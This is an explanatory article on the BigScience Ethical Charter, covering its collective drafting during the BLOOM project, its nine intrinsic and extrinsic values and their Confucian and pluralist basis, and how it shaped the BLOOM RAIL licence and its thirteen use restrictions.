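# The BigScience Ethical Charter: values for building a language model in the open

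## BigScience and the drafting of its charter

Members of BigScience, an open research workshop, wrote the BigScience Ethical Charter in 2021 and 2022 while building a large language model called BLOOM. Over a thousand volunteer researchers joined the workshop, and Hugging Face, a company that makes open-source tools for work on language, coordinated it. The charter is a short statement of nine values, including openness and responsibility. Its drafters wanted it to guide the volunteers' conduct and serve as a starting point for other documents, such as the licence under which BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022.

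### Language models and their owners in 2021

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a passage. CNRS News, a publication of the French national research organisation, describes the learning as a long series of guesses. The model tries to predict the second word of a sentence from the first, then the third, and after each error a procedure called backpropagation adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. BLOOM has about 176 billion of them. Weights matter to arguments about openness because anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, while someone who reaches it only through a company's website can do only what the company allows.

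Developers who publish weights often attach a model card, which states the model's intended uses, limits and test results. They also choose a licence. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains that the MIT licence requires only that later users of the code keep the copyright and permission notices. The GPL, another common software licence, is stricter and requires people who pass on a modified version to do so on the same terms.

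In 2021 few developers of the largest models published their weights. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the rising cost of training ever larger models on ever more data, which left the work mainly to large private laboratories that seldom shared the details. As a result, regulators and the public could respond to harms only after they had happened. BigScience's *Introduction* to its own project describes the problem for researchers, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as the example. Many academic institutions could not use GPT-3, and those that could had no access to its training data or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which they needed to answer many basic questions about bias, limitations and environmental impact. The founders also objected that most such models centred on English, and that companies were wasting energy by each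 training similar models in private.

### How BigScience began and worked

According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the first conversations took place in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI is the French body that designed and built Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, and IDRIS is the CNRS computing centre that runs it. Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks. The three soon decided to use it for a model of roughly 100 billion parameters.

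In February 2021, according to BigScience's timeline, the group applied for 5 million GPU hours on the machine. BigScience's *Founding members* lists Hugging Face, GENCI, IDRIS and French academic teams, including groups in Paris, Toulouse, Lorraine and Dijon, as having helped write the application. The founders then opened the project to researchers abroad. They had in mind CERN, where physicists from many institutions share an instrument that none of them could build alone. After more than 200 people had joined, according to BigScience's *Short history*, the organisers made the project a one-year research workshop, which they thought was the most inclusive and flexible structure available. The workshop opened in May 2021.

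Akiki and colleagues report that the application already stressed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. The finished charter lists all three, with inclusion as "inclusivity", among the five values it treats as ends in themselves.

Members worked in groups, each with a few chairs, and could belong to several at once. The organisers first defined ten groups based on the expertise available and invited participants to start others, and the number grew to 30. The groups' work included designing the model, engineering a very large training run, evaluation, finding and governing data, and communication within the project. An Ethical and Legal Scholarship group supported all the others. It produced the charter and the model's licence, and in January 2022 it ran a week-long event with New York University's law faculty, where legal scholars answered the other groups'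 questions about the law in nine jurisdictions.

Akiki and colleagues concede that a few modelling groups, the engineers and a filtered version of an existing text collection would have been enough to train a multilingual model. The rest of BigScience's structure existed because the founders wanted people affected by the model to be able to help shape how it was made. This structure had drawbacks. For instance, data governance ought to come before data collection, and analysis of the data ought to feed back into governance, but the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so much of this work had to run in parallel.

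Most discussion took place in writing, on Hugging Face's company Slack (a workplace messaging service) and in comments on shared documents that anyone could read. The organisers prioritised writing so that people in distant time zones could take part. They still found live meetings necessary for discussing anything subtle, but these were hard to arrange across every continent.

### Writing the charter

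The drafters first decided what the charter should cover and what kind of ethics it should rest on. They chose value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, together with a Confucian idea of harmony. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022), the second post in the series, members then began brainstorming in a shared document and, after months of biweekly discussion across disciplines, arrived at a list of five values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility.

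These meetings alternated with periods of written comment on Slack and in the document itself. Akiki and colleagues explain the alternation by noting that debates over how to define a value can become emotional, because people are arguing about what they care about, and that the live meetings let participants express those feelings. Pistilli and colleagues connect the method with Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm gets its authority from open argument among the people it concerns. Participants from the working groups also joined in to keep the text consistent with the technical work. Multilingualism, for example, affected the model's design as well as who would feel included.

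Akiki and colleagues write that it took "significant effort" to involve large numbers of members, and that engagement rose only once there was a first draft to discuss. Specialists in applied ethics and law then made a final revision. To have the charter adopted, the drafters sent members a questionnaire. They knew that this left little room for argument over single points, but it reached collaborators who had no time for the ethical discussions. It is unclear whether the questionnaire went out before or after the specialists' revision.

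BigScience made decisions by consensus, which Jernite and colleagues distinguish from unanimity. Discussion continued until the participants had dealt with all the major objections, even if some of them still disagreed. According to Akiki and colleagues, the objections that counted were those of people whom a decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise. Comment threads helped to keep a record of the disagreements. The rule gives considerable discretion to whoever judges whether an objection is minor or has been answered. In a few cases it did not produce a decision, and the participants asked another core organiser to decide. Jernite and colleagues discuss these cases in connection with decisions that affected several working groups, such as project-wide timelines, and mention no such ruling on the wording of the charter.

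### What the charter asked of members

BigScience gives the charter three purposes in its preamble. The first is to establish the project's core values so that contributors can commit to them, individually and together. The second is to serve as a "pivot" for drafting the documents on particular ethical and legal issues. The third is to help BigScience promote its values among other researchers, through publications and popular writing.

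The charter binds the members of BigScience and applies to their activities and to any document that governs part of the project. It does not bind users of BLOOM. The drafters acknowledged that they could not predict every use of their work, and referred readers to the licence and the model card on that subject. Members are responsible for compliance both individually and collectively, but there is no penalty for a breach. Pistilli and colleagues point out that a company can discipline an employee who violates its code of ethics. BigScience, however, was an informal collaboration without its own legal entity, and most of its members worked for someone else. Pistilli and colleagues class ethical charters as soft law, which is not straightforward to enforce without a further document such as a licence.

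A member who disagrees with any of the values has a right to object "at appropriate times and places". The charter does not specify when or where these are, who must hear the objection, or what happens if it succeeds. This makes the right a weak safeguard, although it fits the consensus rule, since dissenters could stay in the project and keep arguing.

The preamble also describes ethics as an ongoing process and promises that BigScience will review, update and adapt the charter when needed.

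### Date, authorship and later history

BigScience seems never to have published the date it adopted the charter, but other evidence places it within a fairly narrow period. The charter refers to the "future" language model, so its drafters were writing before BLOOM was finished. The BLOOM licence, dated 19 May 2022, cites the charter as one of its sources. The version history of BigScience's *ethical-charter* (2022), the charter's page on Hugging Face, shows that the text was uploaded on 8 June 2022 and a web version was added on 12 July.

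The charter lists no author. Giada Pistilli, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the Sorbonne and co-chair of the Ethical and Legal Scholarship group, is the person most closely associated with it. In *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, she says she led the drafting. Polytechnique Insights' profile *Giada Pistilli* uses the milder word "coordinated", and in *Hello ethics world!* (2022), posting as giadap, she invited questions about the "collective drafting". She is probably most fairly described as the coordinator of a collective text.

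Pistilli's employment bears on how independent the work was. According to her résumé, she worked at another firm, Les Petits Bots, until May 2022, when she joined Hugging Face. In the interview, she recalls that Hugging Face raised the possibility of hiring her about six months after the drafting. If that is roughly right, she did much of the work in 2021, before the company employed her.

The promised revision does not appear to have happened. About three years after the upload, BigScience's *ethical-charter* repository still held the charter files of June 2022. Later changes are labelled as an edited readme file and a fix for dark mode, and the inference that the wording stayed the same rests only on those labels. The lack of a revision is unsurprising, because BigScience had held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022, twelve days before the upload. Several working groups carried on for a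 while, but the community that was supposed to revise the charter had begun to disperse.

### How far the charter was "bottom-up"

The preamble describes the charter as the result of a "bottom-up collaboration" that tried to collect the thoughts and opinions of all participants. This description has considerable support, since the drafting took months, any member could comment, and its coordinator did not at first work for the company that ran the project.

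The drafters' own account of participation counts against this. If most of those who engaged did so only after a first draft, then a small group chose the terms in which everyone else discussed the charter, and a questionnaire is better suited to recording agreement with a text than to changing it. Jernite and colleagues accurately credit the charter to the participants "who chose to engage", not to all participants. Some of the themes also predated the drafting. The founders had included openness, inclusion and responsibility in the February 2021 application, which they wrote before most members had heard of the project.

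Hugging Face played a large part in BigScience. GENCI (2022) describes the working groups as "orchestrated by Hugging Face", and CNRS News reports that the company did a significant part of the engineering. Two of its employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, found that the company had filled some leadership roles by hiring, and that these hires kept the project moving during working hours, while silent membership was common among volunteers. BigScience could not pay its contributors. According to Akiki and colleagues, when reaching consensus threatened to overrun a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing its own resources. They think it "far from certain" that the project would otherwise have achieved what it did.

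Nearly all of this evidence comes from participants, many of them Hugging Face employees. Their praise of the process therefore calls for more caution than their admissions, which they had no obvious motive to invent. None of the evidence shows that the company dictated any value or sentence. "Bottom-up" seems a reasonable description of how members worked out the definitions, but a generous one of how the themes were chosen. It is harder to tell how widely the membership endorsed the result, because Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered the questionnaire.

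## The charter's nine values and how they fit together

The charter divides its nine values into five intrinsic values, which BigScience held for their own sake, and four extrinsic values, which it held as means to the intrinsic ones. Most of the definitions are a sentence or two long, and some describe what the project was already doing instead of stating a principle.

### The five intrinsic values

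Inclusivity has the clearest definition. BigScience promises a welcoming process and equal access to whatever the project produces, without discrimination on grounds such as religion, ethnicity, gender, political orientation, age or ability. The definition also includes "a sense of belonging".

The charter does not strictly define diversity. Its entry describes the community as having over 900 researchers and communities from 50 countries, covering over 20 languages, with expertise from different fields and kinds of institution. The implied principle is presumably that the project should keep drawing on people of many backgrounds. Jernite and colleagues come closer to giving a reason when they write that inclusivity is "insubstantial" unless different cultures, scientific fields and organisations take part.

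Reproducibility means that other researchers should be able to repeat BigScience's experiments and confirm its conclusions. Openness applies first to the process, which researchers from anywhere in the world can join, and then to the results. BigScience commits to releasing the results openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". This proviso leaves room to withhold the model or other results if releasing them would be too dangerous, but the charter doesn't specify how large a risk would justify doing so.

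Responsibility applies to contributors both individually and collectively. Its social side is that BigScience intends to benefit the people the project affects. On the environmental side, BigScience commits to developing tools to monitor and lower the carbon footprint and energy use of what it makes. In this entry, BigScience also mentions an open legal playbook, a guide to intellectual property and privacy rights for language researchers.

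### The four extrinsic values

Each extrinsic value serves one intrinsic value.

| Extrinsic value | Intrinsic value it serves | What BigScience undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Openness | Explain its research and technology to the wider public, especially communities that shared data |
| Transparency | Reproducibility | Share meetings and progress within the community, present the work publicly, and build tools to interpret and monitor its models |
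| Interdisciplinarity | Inclusivity | Connect computer science with linguistics, law, sociology, philosophy and other fields |
| Multilingualism | Diversity | Build a system that is multilingual from the start, aiming first at the 20 most spoken languages |

The charter attaches no extrinsic value to responsibility and does not explain why. The omission may not matter much in practice, because the entry on responsibility already names some means of achieving it, such as the carbon tools and the playbook, and the BLOOM licence later supplied another.

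Some of the charter's values could be paired differently. Interdisciplinarity is paired with inclusivity but would serve diversity at least as well, since the diversity entry mentions scientific fields. The transparency entry includes a framework for overseeing the use of BigScience's models, which seems to belong with responsibility. Pistilli and colleagues treat multilingualism as a way to achieve inclusivity, although the charter attaches it to diversity. Each pair probably reflects the main connection the drafters had in mind.

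### Why BigScience wanted replaceable means

The distinction between the two groups comes from value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and bad. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, uses money as an example. Money has only instrumental value, because it would not be worth having if nobody could exchange it for anything else, whereas enjoyment, on some theories, is good in itself. Pistilli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to transparency. If a company openly stated that its AI system collects all of its users' personal data, the system would be transparent, but that would not make it good. They conclude that transparency has positive value only in connection with an intrinsic value, and suggest accountability as that value, though it is not among the charter's nine.

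The charter's footnotes attribute its definitions to page 29 of Heathwood's chapter, but that chapter begins on page 136 of the handbook. The quotations more likely come from Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value* (2015), which starts on page 29 of the same book and which Akiki and colleagues cite for the distinction. Rønnow-Rasmussen separates three ideas often called intrinsic value, of which the charter needs only the first: value for its own sake, value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and value that justifies other values without needing justification itself.

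BigScience sorted its values this way because Akiki and colleagues wanted the intrinsic ones to be "unshakable and long-lasting", while letting the extrinsic ones change with the project. Members could then revise the means without reopening the argument about ends. The accessibility entry, for example, lists the means in use at the time, including tools for exploring the models without writing code, translated calls for participation, and newspaper articles about the project. If one of these stopped working, BigScience could try something else without giving up its commitment to openness.

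Multilingualism is a harder case. BigScience could have pursued diversity without it, for example by recruiting from more countries to build a model in English. But a multilingual model was the workshop's central product, and giving it up would have made BigScience a different project. The entry also gives multilingualism its own purposes, which are to reduce disparities between languages and to share the benefits of the technology more fairly. A more diverse team working only in English would do little for either. BigScience could replace the particular plan, such as which languages to cover and in what order, without giving up multilingualism, and the plan did change.

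Akiki and colleagues have a similar difficulty with interdisciplinarity. They first describe it as a replaceable means to inclusivity, but then write that the two "become essential to each other", which would mean that BigScience could not replace interdisciplinarity.

Some of the five intrinsic values may not be intrinsic either. Heathwood reports an argument that people commonly mistake very reliable means for ends. Reproducibility may be an example, since scientists usually want reproducible results because they help find errors. Openness might be another, as BigScience's founders wanted an open model partly so that outsiders could study its biases. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that "intrinsic" in the charter means roughly "fixed for the purposes of this project". The division would still work on that reading, although the claim is weaker than the one in the text.

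### The case for harmony

Jernite and colleagues explain that the drafters turned to Confucian harmony because they found three Western traditions unsuitable. Virtue ethics starts from good character, utilitarianism judges actions by how much welfare they produce, and deontology starts from duties, but the drafters objected that all three work toward a unified definition of values. BigScience's members came from many cultures and disciplines, so the drafters wanted an approach that would let different values coexist even when they conflicted.

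The charter takes its idea of harmony from the philosopher Chenyang Li, quoting a passage from *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) that describes harmony as relational and contextual, and as presupposing "the coexistence of multiple parties". Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) traces the idea to an ancient comparison with soup. A cook combines water, vinegar, salt and plum with fish or meat, making up for what is lacking and reducing what is excessive, and the result depends on the ingredients being different. In the *Analects*, Confucius contrasts the morally refined person, who harmonises without seeking sameness, with the petty person, who seeks sameness without harmonising. Li stresses that harmony in this sense is not perfect agreement and that it draws energy from tension between different elements. Wong's *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup,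 Society, and State* (2025) also interprets the early Confucian ideal as having room for disagreement and contest.

This ideal is attractive for a large group of volunteers who disagree, but the argument against the Western traditions is weak. Heathwood names W. D. Ross and G. E. Moore as explicit pluralists about what is good. Ross's list includes virtue, knowledge and innocent pleasure, and he did not think any one of them explained the value of the rest. PhilPapers' *value pluralism* counts Ross's deontology and "ideal utilitarianism" as pluralist, and ordinary utilitarianism and, on some readings, Kant's theory as monist. Even Aristotle, the usual starting point for virtue ethics, wrote that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in distinct ways. The drafters' complaint therefore applies to only some Western theories, and their own method of discussion drew partly on Habermas, who is himself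 part of the Western tradition.

Value pluralism does not need harmony. Ross's pluralism did not rely on it, and Li's 2006 article starts from value pluralism and uses it to recommend the Confucian approach to world politics. Harmony adds the advice that people should adjust to one another. Someone could accept pluralism without making any effort to do so.

The BigScience Ethical Charter tends to conflate the claim that there are several basic values with the observation that BigScience's members held different values. A group of one person who cares only about pleasure and another who cares only about knowledge has diverse values, but neither member is a pluralist. The charter's phrase "value pluralism within our community" could refer to either the claim or the observation. The observation is much less controversial, and may have mattered more for running a workshop.

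Confucian thought adds a further tension. Li writes that, for the world, "there is no higher principle than harmony". If harmony ranks above everything else, it resembles the kind of supreme value that pluralists reject. The drafters avoided this problem by treating harmony as a way of working and leaving it off the list of values.

Liberal critics argue that the ideal of harmony sacrifices individuals to the group, and Li concedes that Chinese rulers, from ancient times to the present, have often suppressed individuals in its name. BigScience had no comparable power over its members, who were volunteers and could leave. But any group that prizes balance can put a milder form of the same pressure on individuals, because a person who keeps objecting starts to look like an obstacle.

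The data working groups are an example of harmony in practice. Jernite and colleagues explain in their post on data governance that these groups wrote a separate list of values, because text is about people who have rights of their own. The list includes privacy, consent, fair reward for people whose language data a project uses, and priority for local decisions. None of these is among the charter's nine values, although the entry on responsibility touches on privacy. The second list was an adaptation to a particular kind of work, which the drafters had intended the charter to allow, whereas a single fixed code might have treated the list as a rival.

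### When openness conflicts with responsibility

The charter does not rank its values. Akiki and colleagues explain that, on their pluralist approach, the order may vary without any value becoming less important. The lack of a ranking is a problem when two values support different actions, as openness and responsibility do if a model is useful both to researchers and to people who want to produce disinformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes the general difficulty for pluralists, who have to explain how basic values relate to one another and how anyone can compare them.

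An unranked list of values still allows some comparisons. In Heathwood's example, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop, even if understanding and pleasure are both basic goods. By the same reasoning, BigScience could judge without a ranking that a great gain in openness outweighs a trivial risk. Closer cases are harder. Some pluralists think that two goods can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Heathwood considers the response that either choice is then permissible, but this would be little help to a group deciding whether to release a model, because it would permit both releasing and withholding it.

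The proviso about risk in the openness entry requires members to consider the dangers of a release, so it rules out openness regardless of risk. But it does not explain how to weigh those dangers, and the charter does not mention that its values might conflict. Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, a separate ethical charter, states that some of its values can conflict, such as respect for privacy and the sharing of datasets, and asks researchers to consider the risks. It does not rank its values either, but it does make readers aware that they will have to choose between them.

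The drafters say that discussion settles such cases. Jernite and colleagues write that divergent views should "confront each other" until the participants find a balance, and BigScience's consensus rule was supposed to make this happen. They acknowledge that one decision about privacy tested the process. The project wanted to remove personal information from the training text it took from a general web crawl, which it considered the greatest risk to privacy, but its tools found some kinds of information more accurately than others. If the filters removed too much, the model might fail to learn how people write numbers and dates, but removing too little would expose the people whom the text described. Members of several working groups argued over which categories to remove and eventually agreed on a set of filters, which among other things replaced email addresses with a placeholder.

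This is decent evidence that people with an unranked list of values can reach a decision. It does not show that the decision was right, and most of the people whose information was at stake were not in the discussion. The method also depends on a group that is still meeting, so someone who reads the charter today and faces a similar choice has no such discussion to join.

Most of the charter's values were reasons to publish BLOOM. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, introducing a later post in the BigScience series, connects inclusivity, openness and reproducibility with letting language communities examine the model wherever they are, and responsibility with limiting misuse. BigScience compromised by publishing the weights under a licence with use restrictions, which Pistilli and colleagues describe as responsibility counterbalancing accessibility. The charter allowed this compromise, but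 it would also have allowed a stricter or looser release.

### Inclusivity and diversity: who took part

Akiki and colleagues counted over 1,200 people who registered for BigScience and got access to its communication channels. They traced direct contributions to the released work for 365 of them, about 30 percent. The registration count measures interest and the ease of joining, which is relevant to inclusivity, but it is weak evidence of who did the work. The contributor count probably misses some participation, since a person could influence a decision in a meeting without leaving a trace in the code, data or papers.

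Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 of the 365 contributors to 38 countries of residence, which is good evidence that the contributors were geographically spread out. The charter gives a higher figure of 50 countries, but that figure is earlier and covers the whole community. The largest group lived in the United States. The paper's list of the other countries is evidently incomplete, with only 29 entries. Three of these are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana). Country of residence is also a crude measure of diversity. A Nigerian researcher living in Paris is counted under France, and the number of countries doesn't show how many people came from each or whether they had any influence.

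The organisers tried to share influence over the project. They approached universities, national libraries and advocacy groups early, while the goals were still open, and tried to recruit chairs from varied backgrounds. They worried about "helicopter research", in which wealthy institutions collect material from a community and keep control of the results. But Akiki and colleagues do not break down the chairs by country, so it is hard to judge how well this worked.

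Only 24 people answered the closing survey, equivalent to 2 percent of those who registered. Respondents described the community as inclusive and multicultural, and almost 70 percent said they would join a follow-up project. They rated communication within their own groups highly and communication between groups much lower, and some who joined late found it hard to get oriented. They also criticised the dominance of English, even though multilingualism was one of the project's values. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another field, and most said they worked mainly with other computer scientists. This somewhat weakens the charter's claim to be "constantly building bridges" between disciplines.

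There were too few answers for any of these results to represent the whole membership. People who enjoyed a project are probably more likely to fill in its final questionnaire, so the praise is weaker evidence than the complaints. The survey is most useful as a list of problems that some members had.

### Languages, reproducibility, carbon and law

BigScience first aimed to collect training data in the 20 most spoken languages. It ended up with 46 languages, but Jernite and colleagues report that only 8 of these are among the world's most widely spoken. They do not say how many languages they count as most widely spoken, so this may not mean 8 of the original 20. The plan changed because BigScience covered only languages for which enough speakers volunteered their time. These speakers suggested sources at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and helped choose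 the filters for cleaning the text.

The project therefore gave up some coverage so that people who knew each language could make the choices. This seems a reasonable trade for a group that valued inclusivity, though it left out large populations. The figure of 46 counts languages in the data and does not measure how well BLOOM works in each. Jernite and colleagues also concede that the corpus favours the privileged varieties of each language, which have the most digital text.

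To support reproducibility, BigScience published much of its work as open-source software and documented the roughly 250 sources of its training data, but it did not promise to publish all the data. Jernite and colleagues explicitly refuse to equate reproducible research with open data, because using only freely shareable text would exclude communities that want to take part without losing control of their material. They proposed that regional organisations hold the data and grant access for particular purposes, while everyone could see standard summaries of it. As of June 2022, they were still building this system.

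The proposal is a sensible way to reconcile reproducibility with consent, but it makes retraining BLOOM exactly harder, since a researcher would need permission to use some of the data as well as a supercomputer. Pistilli and colleagues point out that the model card can at least list the hardware required. For most outsiders, reproducibility in practice means running the published weights and checking BigScience's claims about the model's behavior.

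The environmental promise is to monitor the project's carbon footprint and lower it. Akiki and colleagues list work on the footprint among the project's activities, which is evidence of the monitoring. A footprint study alone cannot show that emissions fell, because that requires a comparison with what the project would otherwise have emitted. The founders' hope that one shared model would save others from training their own is even harder to test, because nobody can observe the models that other groups decided not to train.

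The legal playbook is the most concrete result under the value of responsibility. About 30 legal scholars worked on it during the January 2022 event, answering questions on intellectual property, licensing, research exceptions, privacy and prohibited content. Besides North America and Europe, they covered Brazil, China, South Africa, Japan, Colombia and South Korea. They did not cover India, Kenya or Nigeria, where some of the traced contributors lived. BigScience produced the tool that its charter promised, but the playbook doesn't show whether researchers read it or followed its advice. Its answers describe the law as of early 2022, before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

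## How the charter was carried into the BLOOM licence

The charter bound only the members of BigScience, so the project used a separate document, the BigScience RAIL License v1.0, to bind BLOOM's users. The license is dated 19 May, about two months before the model's release (BigScience, 2022). A RAIL, or Responsible AI License, lists forbidden uses and requires users to pass the list on to later users.

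### Ought, shall and can

Pistilli and colleagues assign a different question to each of BigScience's three governance documents. The charter covers how people "ought" to use the technology, in the moral sense; the licence covers how they "shall" use it, as a legal duty; and the model card covers how they "can" use it, given what the model does well and where it fails. The documents depend on one another. The drafters of a licence, for instance, need both values and technical facts to decide what to forbid. If they don't know that a model produces convincing falsehoods, they have little reason to restrict its use in medicine.

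The fullest example is accessibility, which the charter treats as a means to openness. The licence applied this value by letting people share and redistribute BLOOM, with use restrictions added for the sake of responsibility. The model card also applied it by explaining the model in terms non-specialists could follow.

The first step of this example is rather loose, because accessibility in the charter means explaining the research to the wider public, which has little to do with redistribution rights. Those rights follow more directly from openness, and the model card is closer to what the charter calls accessibility. The general division of labour still makes sense, but the drafters of the licence had to interpret the charter and could not have deduced the terms from it.

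### RAILs before BigScience

This type of licence predates the charter. According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the initiative began in 2019 and first released licences for source code and end-user software. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) makes the case for them. Companies and governments had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but compliance was voluntary, and critics feared "ethics washing", the appearance of ethical conduct without the substance. A licence could make some of these principles legally binding.

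Contractor and colleagues demonstrated this by drafting sample clauses. From a principle in the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, they derived a ban on imitating human characteristics in ways that make people confuse an AI system with a human. They based another clause on the technical documentation of a weather model, which was trained on data from the northeastern United States and performed very poorly elsewhere. The clause forbade using the model to forecast weather outside that region. BigScience later used both methods.

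The BLOOM licence cites this paper in a footnote, and Danish Contractor helped write BigScience's account of the model's release. BigScience therefore took the form of the licence from earlier work and used the charter to help decide its contents. The model and its openness were new. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* describes the BLOOM licence as the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model.

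Jernite and colleagues report that BigScience's early discussions focused on a non-commercial licence, but participants found it hard to define a commercial application. They also decided that other features of a use often mattered more to the risk of harm than whether it was commercial. This seems right, since a harassment campaign need not make money, and a company can sell a harmless translation tool.

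### What the licence grants and requires

The licence adapts Apache 2.0. It gives users a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright licence to reproduce and distribute BLOOM and its derivatives, and a similar patent licence to make, use and sell the model. Users lose the patent licence if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. The use restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, but not the accompanying source code, which BigScience had obtained under ordinary open-source terms. The licence does not cover the training data.

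The licence defines "derivative" broadly. The term covers any modification of BLOOM, and any other model created by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights or output in order to make the new model perform similarly. This includes distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another, even if they use only text that BLOOM has generated. The words "in order to" narrow the definition somewhat, because a developer who included some BLOOM text in a large training set without intending to copy BLOOM's performance could reasonably argue that the result is not a derivative.

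Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must give recipients a copy of the licence and include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement with users. They may charge for access and otherwise set their own terms. Distribution includes running the model as an online service, so these duties apply even to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers.

BigScience also reserved the right to restrict uses that violate the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The RAIL Initiative explains that the drafters were thinking of critical failures, where an old version might cause unforeseen harm. The right to restrict use remotely is probably of little use against someone who has downloaded the weights, because the licence doesn't give BigScience a technical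 connection to that person's computer.

### The thirteen use restrictions and their sources

An attachment to the licence lists thirteen forbidden uses, which fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of restriction | What users may not do | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality and harm to children | Break any applicable law; exploit or harm minors | None in particular |
| Harmful or deceptive content | Spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others; spread personal information that could harm someone; generate or spread content without disclosing that a machine wrote it; defame, disparage or harass; impersonate others | Mostly the model card; for personal information, the charter's mention of privacy |
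| Discrimination and manipulation | Discriminate on legally protected grounds; discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or personality; exploit a group's vulnerabilities to distort behaviour harmfully | The charter's value of inclusivity for the first; the draft EU AI Act for the other two |
| High-stakes uses | Make fully automated decisions that damage people's legal rights or create binding obligations; give medical advice or interpret medical results; produce information for justice, policing, immigration or asylum processes | The model card for the first two; the draft AI Act for the third |

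The last column is partly inferred, because Jernite and colleagues do not match their sources to individual restrictions. The sources they name are the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and regulatory proposals, including Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III of the draft AI Act.

The BLOOM licence borrows most clearly from the draft Act. The licence's clause on vulnerable groups closely follows the wording of Article 5, which listed the practices the European Commission proposed to ban. Article 5 also covered social scoring, which was probably the model for the clause on social behaviour and personality. Annex III listed high-risk areas, including law enforcement, asylum and the administration of justice. The draft Act would have allowed AI systems in these areas if their providers met extra requirements, whereas the licence forbids such uses outright.

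The model card's influence is harder to establish. Jernite and colleagues write that preparing the card informed the choice of prohibited uses, and the licence itself cites the card as a basis for some restrictions. But the version of the card that Pistilli and colleagues reprint dates from July 2022, after the licence, and refers readers to the licence. BigScience evidently developed the two documents together. The card also advises against using BLOOM in finance, for scoring job applicants and for surveillance without consent. The licence forbids none of these by name, although particular cases might breach one of its general restrictions.

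Few of the licence's restrictions come directly from the charter. The charter's entry on inclusivity rejects discrimination only in the project's process and in access to its products, so BigScience had to extend the principle to cover what users do to other people. The charter's larger contribution was to make openness and responsibility joint aims. The OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, a catalogue entry on the licence, says that these aims can cause "friction" but are not mutually exclusive.

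The preamble to the licence states that BigScience does not aim to impose its values on users. This is true only in the sense that users need not agree with the charter. They must still accept limits on their conduct that BigScience chose partly because of its values.

### An example: interpreting medical results

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM, training it further on a smaller body of text made up of laboratory reports, and then sells access to a website that explains blood test results to patients. The fine-tuned model is a derivative of BLOOM, and offering it through a website counts as distribution even though patients never receive the weights. The company must therefore put the use restrictions in its terms of service and give recipients of the model a copy of the licence.

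These steps would not make the service compliant, because the licence forbids using the model to interpret medical results. The company would have to prohibit its customers from using the website for its only purpose. A free service would breach the same restriction. The licence makes no exception for a model that performs well in trials or for a doctor who checks each answer.

The company could ask for permission. The RAIL Initiative advises users who have fixed a model's limitations to contact the licensor, who can license the model to them separately for the restricted use. For BLOOM, it is unclear who could agree to this, because the licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand volunteers without a legal entity. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* gives decisions about the licence to two BigScience working groups, but does not explain how a company could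 get a binding answer from them after the workshop ended.

If the company went ahead without permission, someone would have to notice before the licence could be enforced. Contractor and colleagues warn that licensors need a way to detect violations, and a website need not reveal which model it runs on. The RAIL Initiative recommends that a licensor who finds a breach start with a friendly approach. The licensor could then complain to the platform that hosts the model, but this would achieve little if the company kept the model on its own servers. The last resort is a lawsuit for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property.

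BigScience's contributors are the most obvious people to bring such a suit, if they hold rights in the model. Hugging Face might also qualify, since the definition of "licensor" includes entities that distribute BLOOM. A patient who relied on a wrong interpretation would have more reason to sue than either, but the licence does not clearly give patients a right to enforce it. The patient or a public authority might instead rely on ordinary law, such as consumer protection law.

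### Unclear wording

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell raises the question of standing more generally. He was writing about a later licence, but the sentences he discusses also appear in BLOOM's. Distributors must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but the licence does not specify who must be able to enforce them. Distributors may only have to make the restrictions enforceable, not enforce them. They must also "require" their users to comply, which could mean anything from writing a term into a contract to suing people who break it.

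Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. It is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could require developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and could expressly allow people affected by misuse to sue.

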